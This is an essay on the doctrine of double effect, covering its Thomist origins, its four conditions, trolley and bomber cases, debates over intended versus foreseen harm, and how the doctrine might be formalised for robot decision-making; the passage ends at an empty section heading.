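# The Doctrine of Double Effect and Its Relaxation for Robot Dilemmas

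## The principle of double effect and its four conditions

The doctrine of double effect, also called the principle of double effect, is an ethical rule for acts that have both a good effect and a seriously harmful one. It holds that a person may sometimes cause a harm as a foreseen side effect of a proportionate good, even when it would be wrong to cause the same harm as an end or as a means to a good end. Catholic moral theologians developed the doctrine over several centuries, often to address killing, and philosophers, doctors and judges outside the Church have since used it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* collects the standard examples, including a pilot who bombs a military target near civilians, a doctor who gives a dying patient morphine, a soldier who throws himself on a grenade, and a bystander who turns a runaway trolley away from five people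 and towards one.

### Aquinas on killing in self-defence

Accounts of double effect usually start with an article in Thomas Aquinas's thirteenth-century *Summa Theologiae* (part II-II, question 64, article 7), which asks whether a person may kill an attacker to save his own life. Augustine had said no, except for soldiers and holders of public office, and Aquinas lists that view first among the objections. His reply begins with the general claim that "Nothing hinders one act from having two effects, only one of which is intended", in the English translation *Whether it is lawful to kill a man in self-defense*, from the online Christian Classics Ethereal Library. Self-defence has two effects, saving one's own life and killing the aggressor. Aquinas argues that an act's moral kind depends on what the agent intends, and that anything outside the intention is accidental to it. He concludes that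 a man who strikes to stay alive does nothing unlawful, even if the blow kills.

Aquinas limits what a person may do in self-defense. The defender may use no more violence than he needs, because an act with a good intention still becomes unlawful when it is out of proportion to its end. By proportion, Aquinas means that the force fits the purpose. He does not weigh the two lives against each other, though he remarks that a person has a greater duty to look after his own life than another's. Only someone with public authority, such as a soldier fighting the enemy, may intend to kill, and only for the common good and without private hatred.

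Scholars disagree about whether this is already the modern principle because they read the Latin verb *intendere* differently. If it refers only to the final end of an act, then Aquinas forbids the defender to want the death for its own sake but lets him choose it as a means of staying alive, which the modern principle rules out. Vicente Alonso defended that reading in a 1937 dissertation. The Jesuit theologian Joseph Mangan, in *An Historical Analysis of the Principle of Double Effect* (1949), answered that Aquinas also lets public officials "intend" to kill, provided they do it for the common good. The killing in that case is plainly a means, so the verb has to cover means too. This is a good argument, though Mangan claimed only that it makes his reading the more reasonable of the two.

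The later history depends little on the answer. Cardinal Cajetan, commenting on the passage early in the sixteenth century, read it in the modern way and soon began comparing one good with another. He held that a man may use force that will kill a thief even to defend his property, if he has no other way to keep it. Mangan found that by the start of the seventeenth century, theologians were applying the same reasoning to the deaths of innocent people in war and to mortal risks that someone runs in a good cause. They still treated these as separate problems. In 1647 Domingo de Santa Teresa, one of a group of Salamanca theologians called the Salmanticenses, gave what was effectively the first general treatment, in a discussion he had announced as being about illicit sexual pleasure.

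### The four conditions

Mangan's statement of the principle, now the standard one, says that a person may perform an act that he foresees will have both a good and a bad effect if four conditions all hold. Mangan lists proportion last, but it comes second below, next to the other condition that does not depend on the agent's plan.

1. Act condition: no rule forbids the act in itself, apart from its effects.
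2. Proportion condition: the good effects outweigh the bad by enough to justify them.
3. Intention condition: the agent intends the good effect and does not intend the bad one.
4. Means condition: the bad effect is not what brings about the good effect.

The doctrine with all four in force is the strict principle.

The act condition presupposes a list of wrong acts that the doctrine itself does not supply. Two people who accept all four conditions can still disagree about a case if, for example, only one of them thinks that shoving a stranger is wrong whether or not it hurts him.

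Judging proportion takes more than counting lives. The Salmanticenses wanted a weightier reason when the harm is greater, more certain, closer to the act, or preventable in fewer ways once the act is under way. Writers on the doctrine also commonly expect the agent to look for a less harmful route. In the New Catholic Encyclopedia's version of the four conditions, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy prints beside Mangan's, an agent who could get the good effect without the bad one should do so. The political philosopher Michael Walzer went further in 1977 and asked agents to accept extra risk themselves, or give up some of the benefit, to reduce the harm they do.

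### End, means and side effect

The last two conditions depend on the distinction between what a person intends and what he only foresees, which Philippa Foot (1967) explained for readers with no theology in *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect*. In the strict sense, a person intends both his end and the means he uses to achieve it, even if he regrets the means. A side effect is a result he foresees but neither aims at nor uses to achieve his end. Foot borrowed Jeremy Bentham's phrase "oblique intention" for the agent's relation to a side effect, but she did not much mind whether people called it intention, as long as they saw the difference.

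Philippa Foot illustrated the difference between intended and merely foreseen harm with two cases. In the first, the driver of a runaway tram can only steer from a track where five men are working onto a track where one man is working. In the second, rioters will kill five hostages unless a judge produces a culprit, and since he cannot find the real one, he considers framing an innocent man and having him executed. Both choices exchange one life for five, but only the judge's plan requires the death. If the man on the track survived, the driver would have no reason to kill him, because his death would not help save the five. If the condemned man survived the hanging, the judge would have to have him killed some other way. Foot used the cases to explain why people find the doctrine attractive, and went on to argue against it, but they provide a useful test of whether a harm is part of the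 agent's plan, which is whether the plan would still succeed if the harm did not happen. Philosophers disagree about how closely a harm must be connected to the agent's means to count as part of them, but the basic cases do not depend on the answer.

### Two bombers and two trolleys

The two pairs of cases that philosophers discuss most each hold the number of deaths fixed and vary how those deaths come about. In one pair, a tactical bomber attacks a military target and foresees that the bombs will also kill nearby civilians, while a terror bomber attacks civilians so that their deaths will break the enemy's will to fight. Suppose the two raids are equally certain to kill, kill the same number of people, and do equal good.

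The other pair of cases comes from Judith Jarvis Thomson's *The Trolley Problem* (1985). In the first, now usually called Switch, a trolley is heading for five workmen who cannot get off the track, and its driver has fainted. A bystander can throw a switch that sends the trolley onto a spur, where it will kill one workman. In Footbridge, the bystander stands on a bridge over the track next to a very heavy man. Pushing him over the rail will kill him but stop the trolley and save the five. Everyone Thomson asked about Footbridge said the push was impermissible, whereas she assumed that the bystander in Switch may throw the switch.

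| | Tactical bomber | Terror bomber | Switch | Footbridge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act condition | passes | passes | passes | passes, unless shoving a person is wrong in itself |
| Proportion condition | passes | passes | passes | passes |
| Intention condition | passes | fails if "intend" covers means | passes | fails if "intend" covers means |
| Means condition | passes | fails | passes | fails |

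The means condition distinguishes the cases within each pair. If every civilian had been in a deep shelter, the tactical bomber would still have destroyed his target, but the terror bomber would have achieved nothing. Similarly, the five would still live if the workman on the spur jumped clear, but they would die if the heavy man missed the track.

The intention condition can be read in two ways. In Foot's strict sense, an agent intends the means as well as the end, so the terror bomber and the person who pushes fail the third condition along with the fourth. Mangan, applying the conditions to Aquinas, took the third to concern only the final end. On that reading both agents pass it, since neither wants anyone dead for its own sake. The verdict on these four cases is the same on both readings. Verdicts can differ if the means condition is dropped and the intention condition kept, because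 the remaining restriction then depends entirely on what counts as intended.

Footbridge may also fail the act condition in the first row. Thomson explains the trolley cases without double effect. She thinks the bystander at the switch may turn a threat to five people onto one, as long as his means do not themselves infringe anyone's rights. Turning a trolley infringes nobody's rights, but toppling a man off a bridge infringes his, even if he lands unhurt. Anyone who adds infringing that right to the list of forbidden acts will reject the push under the act condition and never reach the means condition.

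### Doing, allowing and the limits of the test

The distinction between means and side effect is separate from the distinction between doing harm and allowing it, though people often confuse the two. None of the four conditions depends on whether the agent does the harm or allows it. Foot's tram driver kills a man without aiming at his death. A person can also aim at a death and merely allow it, as in Foot's example of someone who withholds food from a beggar because researchers need bodies. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* describes a man who lets a child drown in order to inherit the child's fortune.

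Foot thought this a serious gap. She imagined a hospital that can save five patients by making a gas, but making it will release lethal fumes into the room of a sixth patient who cannot be moved. The staff do not want him to die, and his death plays no part in the cure. With five lives against one, the case appears to pass all four conditions, just as Switch does. But Foot judged that the hospital may not go ahead, and Thomson later agreed. Foot argued that the duty not to injure people is stricter than the duty to aid them. The tram driver will injure someone whatever he does, so he should injure as few people as he can, whereas the hospital would injure one patient to aid others.

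A defender of double effect can allow the gas, or can reply that saving five lives does not justify taking one in that setting, which makes the verdict depend heavily on the proportion condition. Foot's alternative also faces a problem, which Thomson designed Switch to show. Her bystander, unlike Foot's driver, would kill nobody by doing nothing. If he turns the trolley, he injures one person to aid five, yet this still seems permissible. Thomson withdrew that verdict in 2008, arguing that if most people would not turn the trolley onto themselves, they are not entitled to turn it onto a stranger. Switch remains the textbook example of an act that passes the strict principle, and most people accept turning the trolley, though that verdict is open to dispute.

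Passing all four conditions makes an act permissible but not obligatory. Mangan's wording is that a person "may licitly perform" it. Similarly, in 1985 Thomson thought that the bystander may throw the switch but is not morally required to. If several acts pass, the doctrine does not rank them, except that the expectation of minimising harm rules out the more harmful of two ways to achieve the same good. An act that passes may also have to meet further requirements. The usual tactical bomber example includes no warning, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points to the customary law of war, under which an attacker must take feasible precautions, give effective warning where circumstances allow, and, as far as feasible, move civilians under his own control away from military objectives.

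Defenders of the doctrine also disagree about what follows when an act fails the means condition. In traditional Catholic use, killing an innocent person as a means is always forbidden. A secular version can be milder, requiring a stronger justification for harm as a means than for the same harm as a side effect, but not always forbidding it. The philosopher Warren Quinn took a view of this kind in 1989.

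### Pain relief, and how people misread the doctrine

The doctrine's main practical use is in medicine. A doctor gives a terminally ill patient enough morphine to stop her pain and foresees that it may shorten her life. Her death is not the means of relieving the pain, so the act is permissible if the pain is bad enough. A doctor who gives the same dose so that death will end the suffering fails the means condition. Chief Justice William Rehnquist used this reasoning in a 1997 United States Supreme Court judgment that rejected arguments for letting terminally ill patients ask doctors for help in dying.

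The medical assumption behind the morphine example is mostly wrong. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, which relies on a 2003 review by Sykes and Thorns and a 1998 survey by Susan Anderson Fohr, opioids do not normally hasten death when doctors give them properly and adjust the dose carefully. Believing that they do may lead doctors and families to leave pain undertreated. The example still illustrates the doctrine's logic if we suppose that the drug shortens the patient's life. But if the patient would welcome an earlier death, it is doubtful that there is a bad effect for the doctrine to excuse.

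A common misreading is that double effect excuses any harm the agent did not intend. Nobody may treat the pain of kidney stones with a lethal dose of morphine, even if the only aim is to relieve the pain. Foot discussed a real case of merchants who sold cooking oil they knew to be poisonous, and who could truthfully have said that the deaths were no part of their plan. She compared them with imaginary gravediggers who hand out the same oil to drum up business, and so need people to die. Both groups are murderers. A supporter of double effect can agree, because the merchants fail the proportion condition, since earning a living cannot justify the deaths whether or not they are intended.

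Proportion is only one of the four conditions, but others make the opposite mistake and treat it as decisive. Under the strict principle, a large enough good does not make up for failing any of the other three. If proportion were decisive, Footbridge would be as acceptable as Switch, and the judge could hang the innocent man.

Applying the doctrine also requires deciding which harms it covers. A surgeon who amputates a limb to save a life causes harm as a means. No sensible version of double effect condemns this, so its defenders normally restrict it to grave harms such as killing, or consider the harm's purpose and whether a gentler option exists. If a programmer classed every loss as a "bad effect" and applied the means condition literally, a robot surgeon would not amputate, even to save a life.

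### Why roboticists took an interest

The doctrine of double effect combines prohibitions with a measure of good and bad results. A machine given only prohibitions has no way to compare two permitted acts that both hurt somebody, while one told only to maximise good results would push a man off a footbridge to save more people. In *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect*, Govindarajulu and Bringsjord (2017) assume both a ranking of acts into kinds such as forbidden, neutral and obligatory, and a utility function, which assigns each result a number for how good or bad it is. The act condition relies on the ranking. The proportion condition requires the sum of the utilities to show a net benefit above a fixed threshold, and the intention and means conditions limit what that benefit can justify.

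Their second reason is that people already seem to judge this way. They cite experiments by Marc Hauser and colleagues in which large numbers of participants, whatever their background, gave answers to trolley problems that fitted the doctrine. If the public will expect robots to handle such cases much as a person would, and to explain their decisions afterwards, a principle that matches human verdicts is a natural one to build in.

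Mangan warned in 1949 that the principle is not an "inflexible rule or mathematical formula" and that moralists who apply it to identical cases frequently reach opposite conclusions. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord nevertheless wrote it as a formula in a formal logic and ran it on small versions of Switch and Footbridge, with two people to save instead of five. Their program classified the switch as permissible and the push as impermissible because the push failed the means condition alone. The push passed the intention condition because the simulated agent's only intention was that the two people should not die. The program derived that intention from an obligation that Govindarajulu and Bringsjord had supplied.

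## The line between intended and foreseen harm

Both the intention condition and the means condition require sorting an act's results into those that are part of the agent's plan and those that merely accompany it. This looks easy in the standard pair of bomber cases, but Jonathan Bennett made it look very hard by changing one detail of the terror bomber's plan in *Morality and Consequences*, a set of lectures from 1980. He also doubted that the distinction matters morally, and philosophers still argue about both points.

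### The problem of closeness

Bennett's terror bomber wants to demoralize the enemy population by making it believe that thousands of civilians are dead. For that, he needs their bodies to be "inoperative" only until the war ends. His plan would work just as well if they all got up again the day after the surrender, though he knows they will not. Their condition counts as death because it is permanent, but his plan does not require it to be permanent, so their deaths look like a side effect. He therefore seems to pass the means condition, a result that no defender of the doctrine wants.

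The case depends on Bennett's general rule that if a result has two features and the agent needs only one of them, the agent intends only that one. He gives the example of a politician who breaks up a trade union so that it cannot call a strike in December. The politician is sure that the union will never re-form, but he would not mind if it recovered in January, so he ends the union for good without intending to. Likewise, an arsonist needs the building to be in ashes only until the insurance company pays.

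In the craniotomy case, a surgeon crushes the head of a child during labour because the mother will otherwise die. He has to change the shape of the head, and the child's death contributes nothing to that. Many Roman Catholic moralists condemn this operation but allow a surgeon to remove a pregnant woman's cancerous womb, which also kills the child. Bennett could find no way to separate the two, since a rule against killing would condemn both operations and limiting it to intentional killing would condemn neither.

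Foot had noticed the difficulty in 1967, in a discussion that *Quinn on Double Effect* (Fischer, Ravizza and Copp, 1993) calls a classic presentation. A fat man gets stuck in the mouth of a cave, and the explorers trapped behind him will drown in rising water unless they blast him out with dynamite. They might say they only want to blow him into small pieces and merely foresee that he will die. Foot thought supporters of double effect would rightly reject this excuse, but would struggle to say how close a result must be to someone's aim to count as part of it. Philosophers have since called this the problem of closeness. According to *The Closeness Problem* (Stuchlik, 2021), intentions are so fine-grained that hardly anyone ever has to intend harm, so the doctrine excludes very little unless its defenders add a criterion of closeness, which is extremely hard to state.

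The lawyer Charles Fried wrote that crushing a man or putting a bullet through him just is harming him, so nobody can intend the first without intending the second. Bennett answered with the example of a man who pulls a trigger and accidentally kills his wife. His pulling the trigger was his killing her, but he intended to pull the trigger and did not intend to kill her. A person can therefore intend an act under one description but not under another.

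A simpler reply works against the terror bomber. Delaney, in *Two Cheers for "Closeness"*, points out that the bomber makes the civilians look dead by killing them, so he intends their deaths as a means to that appearance. Alexander Pruss gives the same answer in *Plans and their Accomplishment* but adds a case that it does not cover. Someone plans to kill the first mammal he sees in a zoo, and that mammal is a human being. His plan requires the death of a mammal, but not of a person. The reply does not cover the craniotomy either, because the child's death is a result of the surgeon narrowing its head, not his means of narrowing it.

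Jeff McMahan pointed out in *Revising the Doctrine of Double Effect* (1994) that this reply may also rule out lethal self-defence, which Aquinas's article set out to permit. If killing civilians is the bomber's means of making them look dead, then killing an attacker may equally be the defender's means of stopping him.

### Asking what the agent would have done

The rough test from Foot's cases was whether the plan would succeed without the harm. Bennett made it more exact, starting from Anscombe's view that a person's intentions depend on which of his beliefs explain what he does. Bennett asked whether each bomber would have been less likely to go ahead if he had believed that no civilians would die. The answer depends on what else we let change along with that belief.

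If we change only each bomber's belief that his raid will kill people, both go ahead. The terror bomber still believes, oddly, that his raid will lower morale, and the tactical bomber still believes that his will destroy the factory. If we also change everything that each man would infer from the absence of deaths, both call off the raid. The tactical bomber knows that he cannot hit the factory without killing the people around it, so he would infer that a raid with no deaths had missed. The two men choose differently only if we change their beliefs about what the deaths would cause and keep their beliefs about what would have caused the deaths. The terror bomber then expects no loss of morale and stays at home, while the tactical bomber still expects to destroy the factory and flies.

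This is the clearest account available of how the two standard bombers differ, and it does not depend on how anyone describes the act. Unfortunately, it also implies that some people did not intend a harm when they should count as intending it. Morale would still collapse if the civilians' condition were not permanent and nothing that its permanence causes took place. Similarly, the mother would still live if the child did not die.

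The philosopher Gilbert Harman suggested a limit on when we can say that a bomber does not intend the deaths, and Bennett partly accepted it. An agent who has never distinguished "dead" from "out of action until the war ends" thinks of them as one thing, so we should not say that he intends only the second. But then a bomber could presumably clear himself of intending the deaths just by thinking of the distinction, and asking him Bennett's question would make him think of it. *Byproducts, Side-Effects, and the Law of War* (2023) discusses such a "sophisticated" terror bomber, for whom the deaths could be side effects of making people appear dead. This is a problem for anyone who wants to use double effect to explain why humanitarian law treats terror bombing and strategic bombing differently.

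### Intentions as parts of plans

The philosopher Michael Bratman, in *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987), identified intentions by their role in planning. According to The Information Philosopher's *Double Effect*, he drew on Anscombe's descriptions of terror bombing in the Second World War and on Bennett's cases. His Terror Bomber intends to kill the children in a school to terrorise the enemy. His Strategic Bomber intends to destroy a munitions factory next to the school and expects this to kill the children.

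Terror Bomber has to work out how to kill the children, which may mean choosing an hour when the school is full. He also has to avoid plans that conflict with killing them. If he expects that moving troops nearby would make the enemy evacuate the school, he must give up either the troop movement or the bombing. Finally, he will keep track of where the children are and change his aim if they move. Strategic Bomber does not have to work out how to kill the children. He can order the troop movement without disrupting his plan, and in the air he tracks the factory rather than the school. An intention therefore raises problems for further reasoning, rules out incompatible plans and guides conduct, while expecting a side effect does none of these.

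Bennett had already considered the idea that the two bombers differ in what they steer towards. If you survive the raid, the tactical bomber may be glad, whereas the terror bomber has reason to drop another bomb on you. Bennett replied that the tactical bomber also pursues a path that leads to your death. He overcomes political opposition, evades the air defences and repairs his bomb sight, and he departs from that path only at the very end. Bennett also objected that the doctrine is supposed to apply even when the deaths are certain, in which case neither bomber needs to improvise. This second objection is weaker against Bratman, because his Terror Bomber has to plan the deaths whether or not anything goes wrong. The first is harder to answer. Bratman describes a real psychological difference, but showing that it matters morally takes a separate argument.

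Bratman's account does not support the traditional verdict on craniotomy. The surgeon is working out how to narrow the head. He would not reject another treatment because it might keep the child alive, and if the child survived he would not try again. The case of the bomber who needs the civilians only to look dead depends on how he reasoned. If he asked himself how to make them look dead and settled on killing them, he planned their deaths. If he went straight from wanting them to look dead to choosing the bombs, perhaps he did not. The usual descriptions of the cases leave out this reasoning. In *Double Effect and Terror Bombing*, Di Nucci complains that the standard pair of cases leaves open both what the two men are thinking and whether their circumstances are otherwise the same, so something other than intention may explain why we judge them differently.

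### Intending to involve the victim

Quinn (1989), in *Actions, intentions, and consequences*, bases the distinction on whether the agent intends to involve the victims, rather than whether he intends to harm them. An agent harms people directly when he deliberately involves them in something because their involvement serves his purpose, and they come to harm at least partly through it. He harms them indirectly when he intends no such involvement, or when the involvement he intends does not contribute to the harm. Harm can be direct even if it is neither useful to the agent nor especially close to what is useful to him.

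Quinn's version handles both original problem cases. The terror bomber needs to bomb the civilians, whether or not he needs them dead. The surgeon needs to do something to the child's head that kills the child. By contrast, a different surgeon who removes a cancerous womb would perform the same operation if the womb were empty, so his agency is indirect. Like other milder versions of the doctrine, Quinn's makes direct harm harder to justify but doesn't always forbid it.

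Quinn discusses a harder case, which he attributes to David Lewis. Enemy leaders watching from a distance will be convinced that their city has been destroyed when they see the bombs explode above it, an instant before the blast reaches anyone. The bomber therefore doesn't need to affect the civilians' bodies. Quinn replied that the bomber still intends his bombs to explode over the civilians, and so involves them. Fischer and colleagues changed the case so that an optical illusion convinces the leaders slightly earlier, as the plane makes its final approach, and from that point an automatic process releases the bombs and nobody can stop it. The bomber now needs nothing from the civilians, so Quinn would have to call his agency indirect. Yet this raid is surely no easier to justify than the one in Lewis's case.

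In their best example, Jack is in the library and wants to ask Mary for a date without Sam listening. He tells Sam a made-up story about music at a coffeehouse, knowing that drunk drivers are racing along the route and that one of them will kill Sam. Sam's death is as useless to Jack as the civilians' deaths are to the tactical bomber. But Jack deliberately involves Sam in something that serves his purpose and kills Sam, so the harm is direct on Quinn's definition. Quinn might answer that only Sam's absence from the library serves Jack's purpose, and that the harm comes from the drive, which is incidental. But then the terror bomber can say that only the appearance of death serves his purpose, and that the harm comes from the deaths, which are incidental. Quinn needs to say how closely the useful part of an act must be tied to the harmful part, which is the problem of closeness again.

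Other counterexamples from Fischer and colleagues are less damaging. In one, we send Mary to carry a box away from some valuable books without telling her that it contains a bomb. In another, we send her to put the books in a steel case, and she absent-mindedly carries off the bomb instead. Both times she dies and the books survive, but Quinn seems to count the first harm as direct and the second as indirect, as if Mary's mistake made our conduct easier to justify. In *Three Cheers for Double Effect* (2014), Dana Nelkin and Samuel Rickless defend a secular doctrine based on Quinn's distinction. They limit it to cases where the good cannot happen without somebody coming to harm, and where no lesser harm would do. That limit appears to exclude the bomb cases, since Fischer and colleagues stipulate that a robot could have done Mary's job. It also excludes Jack, who could have waited for another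 day, but not the bomber who relies on an illusion.

Quinn's definition also covers acts that most people approve of. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a surgeon who performs a dangerous operation on a dying patient, and a parent who throws a child from a burning building. Each deliberately involves someone in something risky to serve a purpose, and if the patient or child dies, that involvement causes the death. Quinn may be able to exempt them, because according to Fischer and colleagues he has in mind only agents who violate the victim's rights. A surgeon whose patient consents presumably violates none. But then Quinn relies partly on a theory of rights to separate permissible acts from impermissible ones, which the distinction was meant to do.

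The table compares the three approaches. The first column of verdicts uses the version of Bennett's test that separates the standard bombers.

| | Bennett's test | Bratman's planning roles | Quinn's involvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tactical bomber | side effect | side effect | indirect |
| Terror bomber who needs deaths | intended | intended | direct |
| Terror bomber who needs only the appearance of death | side effect | depends on how he planned | direct |
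| Craniotomy | side effect | side effect | direct |
| Removal of a cancerous womb | side effect | side effect | indirect |
| Bomber who relies on an optical illusion | side effect | side effect | indirect |

Some defenders define intended harm narrowly and accept the verdicts that follow. Moschella (2023), in *Contextualizing, Clarifying, and Defending the Doctrine of Double Effect*, says that an agent intends only what belongs to the proposal he adopts, meaning his end and the steps he thinks necessary to reach it. Everything else is a side effect, even if it is certain and cannot be separated from those steps. By that standard, the surgeon need not intend the child's death. This view is consistent, but it gives up the traditional contrast between the two operations, and its defenders need some other rule to protect the child.

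### Whether intention affects permissibility

Even a sharp line between intended and foreseen harm would not show that crossing it makes an act wrong. Bennett considered the likely reasons why it might and found none that satisfied him. Both bombers are pleased to hear that civilians have died, the tactical bomber because the deaths are evidence that he hit the factory, so pleasure does not make the terror bomber worse. Both are also reluctant to kill, since the terror bomber would rather lower morale without killing anyone if he could, so reluctance does not make the tactical bomber better. The remaining difference is that the terror bomber welcomes the deaths for what they will cause, while the tactical bomber welcomes them for what must have caused them. Bennett could not see why this should matter morally.

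Thomson and T. M. Scanlon raised a different objection. Scanlon's version, in his half of Scanlon and Dancy's *Intention and Permissibility* (2000), begins with a case that seems to favour the doctrine. A hospital may give its whole supply of a drug to five patients who need a little each, even though a sixth, who needs all of it, will die. In a second case, the five need organs instead, and the sixth patient's organs will save them if he dies soon. Here the hospital is not permitted to withhold the drug from him. Withholding it would be the same act as before, with the same number of deaths, so the natural explanation for the difference is that this time the hospital would intend him to die.

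Scanlon objects with the case of a military commander who asks his prime minister whether a planned raid is morally permissible. The raid is expected to destroy a munitions plant and kill some civilians, and their deaths will probably also weaken public support for the war. It would be absurd for the prime minister to answer that it depends on which of these results the commander intends.

1. A person who asks whether an act is permissible is deciding what to do.
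2. A moral principle guides that decision by picking out the facts that count for and against the act.
3. The relevant facts here are the military value of the plant, the expected number of civilian deaths and the precautions available. The commander does not also have to find out what his own intention would be.
4. Those facts therefore settle whether the raid is permissible, and his intention does not.
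5. His intention shows what he treated as a reason, so it matters when others judge how he deliberated and what sort of person he is.

On this view, people mistake a correct criticism of the agent for an explanation of why the act is wrong. Scanlon draws a comparison with someone who breaks a promise for profit. We may say that he was wrong to put profit first, but the act is wrong because he promised. Thomson describes a doctor who hates her dying patient and enjoys giving him the lethal dose of painkiller that he needs and wants. Her motive is bad, but the patient should not have to wait for a doctor with better motives.

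Scanlon argues that terror bombing is still wrong because the rules of war permit deadly force only against military objectives, and a crowd of civilians is not one, even if killing them would end the war sooner. A raid on the plant that also demoralises the country is permissible exactly when the same raid would be permissible without that effect. Similarly, other patients' need for organs does not cancel the duty to treat the sixth patient, because a person's body is not a resource that others have a claim on.

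McMahan (2009) argues against the third premise in *Intention, Permissibility, Terrorism, and War*. Hardly anyone who thinks intentions matter has told people to examine their own intentions before acting, and someone who sincerely asks for advice has often not yet formed an intention. But suppose a pilot already intends to bomb a military site because the explosion will demolish the children's hospital next door and terrify the enemy. He can ask whether he may drop the bombs for that reason. Thomson agrees that the reason does not justify killing the children, and McMahan sees nothing odd in telling the pilot that he may not act for that reason.

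Scanlon replies that people can choose what to do but not what to see as a reason, so it makes no sense to permit an act for one reason and forbid it for another. McMahan answers with the case of someone who could easily save a stranger but cares nothing for her. The only reason to save her is that she needs saving, and he cannot choose to see that as a reason. If permissibility covered only what he could choose in this sense, he would do nothing wrong by letting her die. McMahan adds that defenders of the doctrine have only ever required that people not act for a wrongful reason, not that they act for the best one. Someone who refrains from theft purely for fear of prison meets that standard.

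Thomson's hardest case for defenders of the doctrine is Alfred, who gives his dying wife what he believes is poison, intending to kill her, when it is actually the only cure. Thomson says that surely he may give it to her. McMahan replies that the answer depends on whether "permissible" means permissible given the agent's beliefs, his evidence or the facts. This reply is fair, but it shows that the case is a poor test of whether intention affects permissibility, so the case helps neither side.

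Frances Kamm, who also rejects the relevance of intention here, argues that if the tactical raid may go ahead, its victims cannot complain that the pilot has the wrong reason for killing them, since his reason makes no difference to what happens to them. Quinn thought that they could complain, because people's rights protect them more strongly against intended harm than against foreseen harm. McMahan supports Quinn with a case about killing and letting die. An enemy is about to murder a man. You could stop her only by suffering several broken bones, so you may let him die. But you want his organs for transplant, and she might damage them, so you shoot him first. He is no worse off, yet most people think you may not shoot him. Anyone who agrees accepts that a fact about the agent can make an act wrong without making the victim's fate worse. That removes one reason for dismissing intentions,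 though a critic can still say that killing is done to the victim, while having a bad reason is not.

McMahan also limits what his view implies for other people. A commander with a justified target might have to choose between two pilots. One would fly for the right reason but would probably miss. The other is an excellent pilot but would fly only to kill the children next door. McMahan thinks that the second pilot would act impermissibly, but that the commander may send him anyway. Whether the pilot does wrong depends on his intention, but that intention gives the commander only a weak reason to stop him. This position is closer to Scanlon's than it first appears.

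Other defenders give a different account of intention's role in the doctrine. FitzPatrick (2003), in *Acts, intentions, and moral permissibility*, says that critics misunderstand that role, and he distinguishes a type of act from a single instance of it so that the verdict does not depend on one agent's character. Delaney, in *The Doctrine of Double Effect*, also separates judging the act from judging the agent, holding that a terror bomber who regrets the killings still does something impermissible. Moschella instead ties the act to the person, arguing that what people choose, even reluctantly and only as a means, shapes who they are more deeply than what they merely accept. Scanlon could grant that and still call it a judgment of the agent. It bears on the act only if permissibility depends partly on how an act forms the agent's character, which *Intentions, motives and the doctrine of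 double effect* claims and the critics deny.

Moschella's other main argument is that every choice leaves some good unserved, so no one could obey an absolute ban on causing unintended damage. If there are absolute bans at all, they must apply to what people intend. This is persuasive to someone who already believes in absolute bans, but much less useful to a secular defender such as Quinn, who argues instead that to harm people directly is to presume that they are available for one's purposes. Reibetanz (1998), in *A problem for the doctrine of double effect*, objects that people can also do some of the permitted acts for such objectionable reasons, in which case Quinn's rationale would condemn acts that the doctrine is meant to allow.

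### One principle or several exceptions

Alison McIntyre raised a different objection in 2001, that the cases grouped under double effect may have little in common. A person may kill in self-defence because the person he kills is attacking him, and a doctor may sedate a dying patient because the patient is in agony and agrees to it. A pilot may risk civilian lives only within rules about targets, warnings and precautions. On this view, these specific principles justify the acts, and the requirement of a proportionate reason is too vague to add much. The cases look like applications of one principle because Catholic moralists started from an absolute ban on killing and made exceptions by calling each death unintended. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents McIntyre's objection alongside a similar one by Nancy Davis.

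Moschella replies that the principle looks arbitrary only when it is separated from its theory, just as Newton's second law would puzzle someone who knew the formula but no physics. For those who accept natural law ethics, a single norm, never to intentionally destroy a basic human good, explains why intention matters in all of these cases. Readers who reject that theory can still accept Quinn's claim, which Nelkin and Rickless also defend, that direct harm needs more justification than indirect harm. McIntyre's charge is most effective against double effect as a source of permissions, and Quinn's comparative claim could be true even if consent and the right of self-defence explain why particular acts are allowed. On that reading, a robot that finds all four conditions satisfied has met one requirement for acting, but it may still lack the patient's consent.

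### What a programmer has to decide

Bennett's test is easy to program. Given a model of causes and effects, a program can delete the harm, delete whatever the harm would have caused, and check whether the goal still comes about. The result depends on the model's terms. The terror bomber's plan fails the test if the only term for the civilians' condition is "dead", but it can pass if there are separate terms for "out of action this month" and "out of action for good". Harman's point about undivided thoughts thus becomes a matter of which terms the programmer chooses, and the programmer might choose them for convenience without noticing that the choice settles a moral question.

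A test like Quinn's needs different data. The program has to record what its plan requires of each person, including where they must be and what must happen to their bodies, and compare that with how each person comes to harm. The test would rule out the craniotomy, but also risky surgery and the rescue from the burning building, unless someone writes an exception for patients who consent or for people the act is meant to save. The programmer also has to choose between an absolute rule, which rejects any plan that uses a death as a means, and a comparative rule, which requires a figure for how much more good it takes to justify a direct harm than an indirect one.

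Moral disapproval may influence people's judgments about which harms are intended, which is a reason for caution about using those judgments in place of a theory. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, experiments by the psychologist and philosopher Joshua Knobe found that people are more likely to say that someone brought about a result intentionally when they disapprove of it. Suppose a man turns a trolley onto a worker to spare a rare wildflower. Someone may say that he intended the worker's death, but that a bystander who turns the trolley to save five people only foresaw it, although the worker's death helps neither of them achieve their goal. A program trained on such labels would tend to learn which acts people condemn, so it could not use intention as independent evidence that an act is wrong.

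Finally, the programmer must decide whether the test applies to the plan the machine actually formed or to any plan that could produce the same movements. Frugé (2019), in *Possible intentions and the doctrine of double effect*, considers possible intentions because many people find it absurd for an act's permissibility to depend on the agent's actual intention. Suppose a machine plans to bomb a plant only because it predicts that the bombing will terrify the population. A test of the actual plan rejects the raid, but a test of possible plans approves it if some other plan, aimed at the plant alone, would justify dropping the same bombs at the same moment. The second test gives the answer Scanlon's prime minister would give, and it doesn't require a record of what the machine was aiming at.

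## The principle written in logic for a robot

The 2017 program by Govindarajulu and Bringsjord, two logicians at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute, uses the machine's actual intention and rejects any act in which a harm is the means to a good. To find the means, it deletes people from its description of the world and works out what would happen without them. Its inputs are a set of background facts, a situation, an agent, an act, a time, and a horizon, which is the last moment whose effects count. It then checks the act against four formal clauses.

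### A logic for belief and intention

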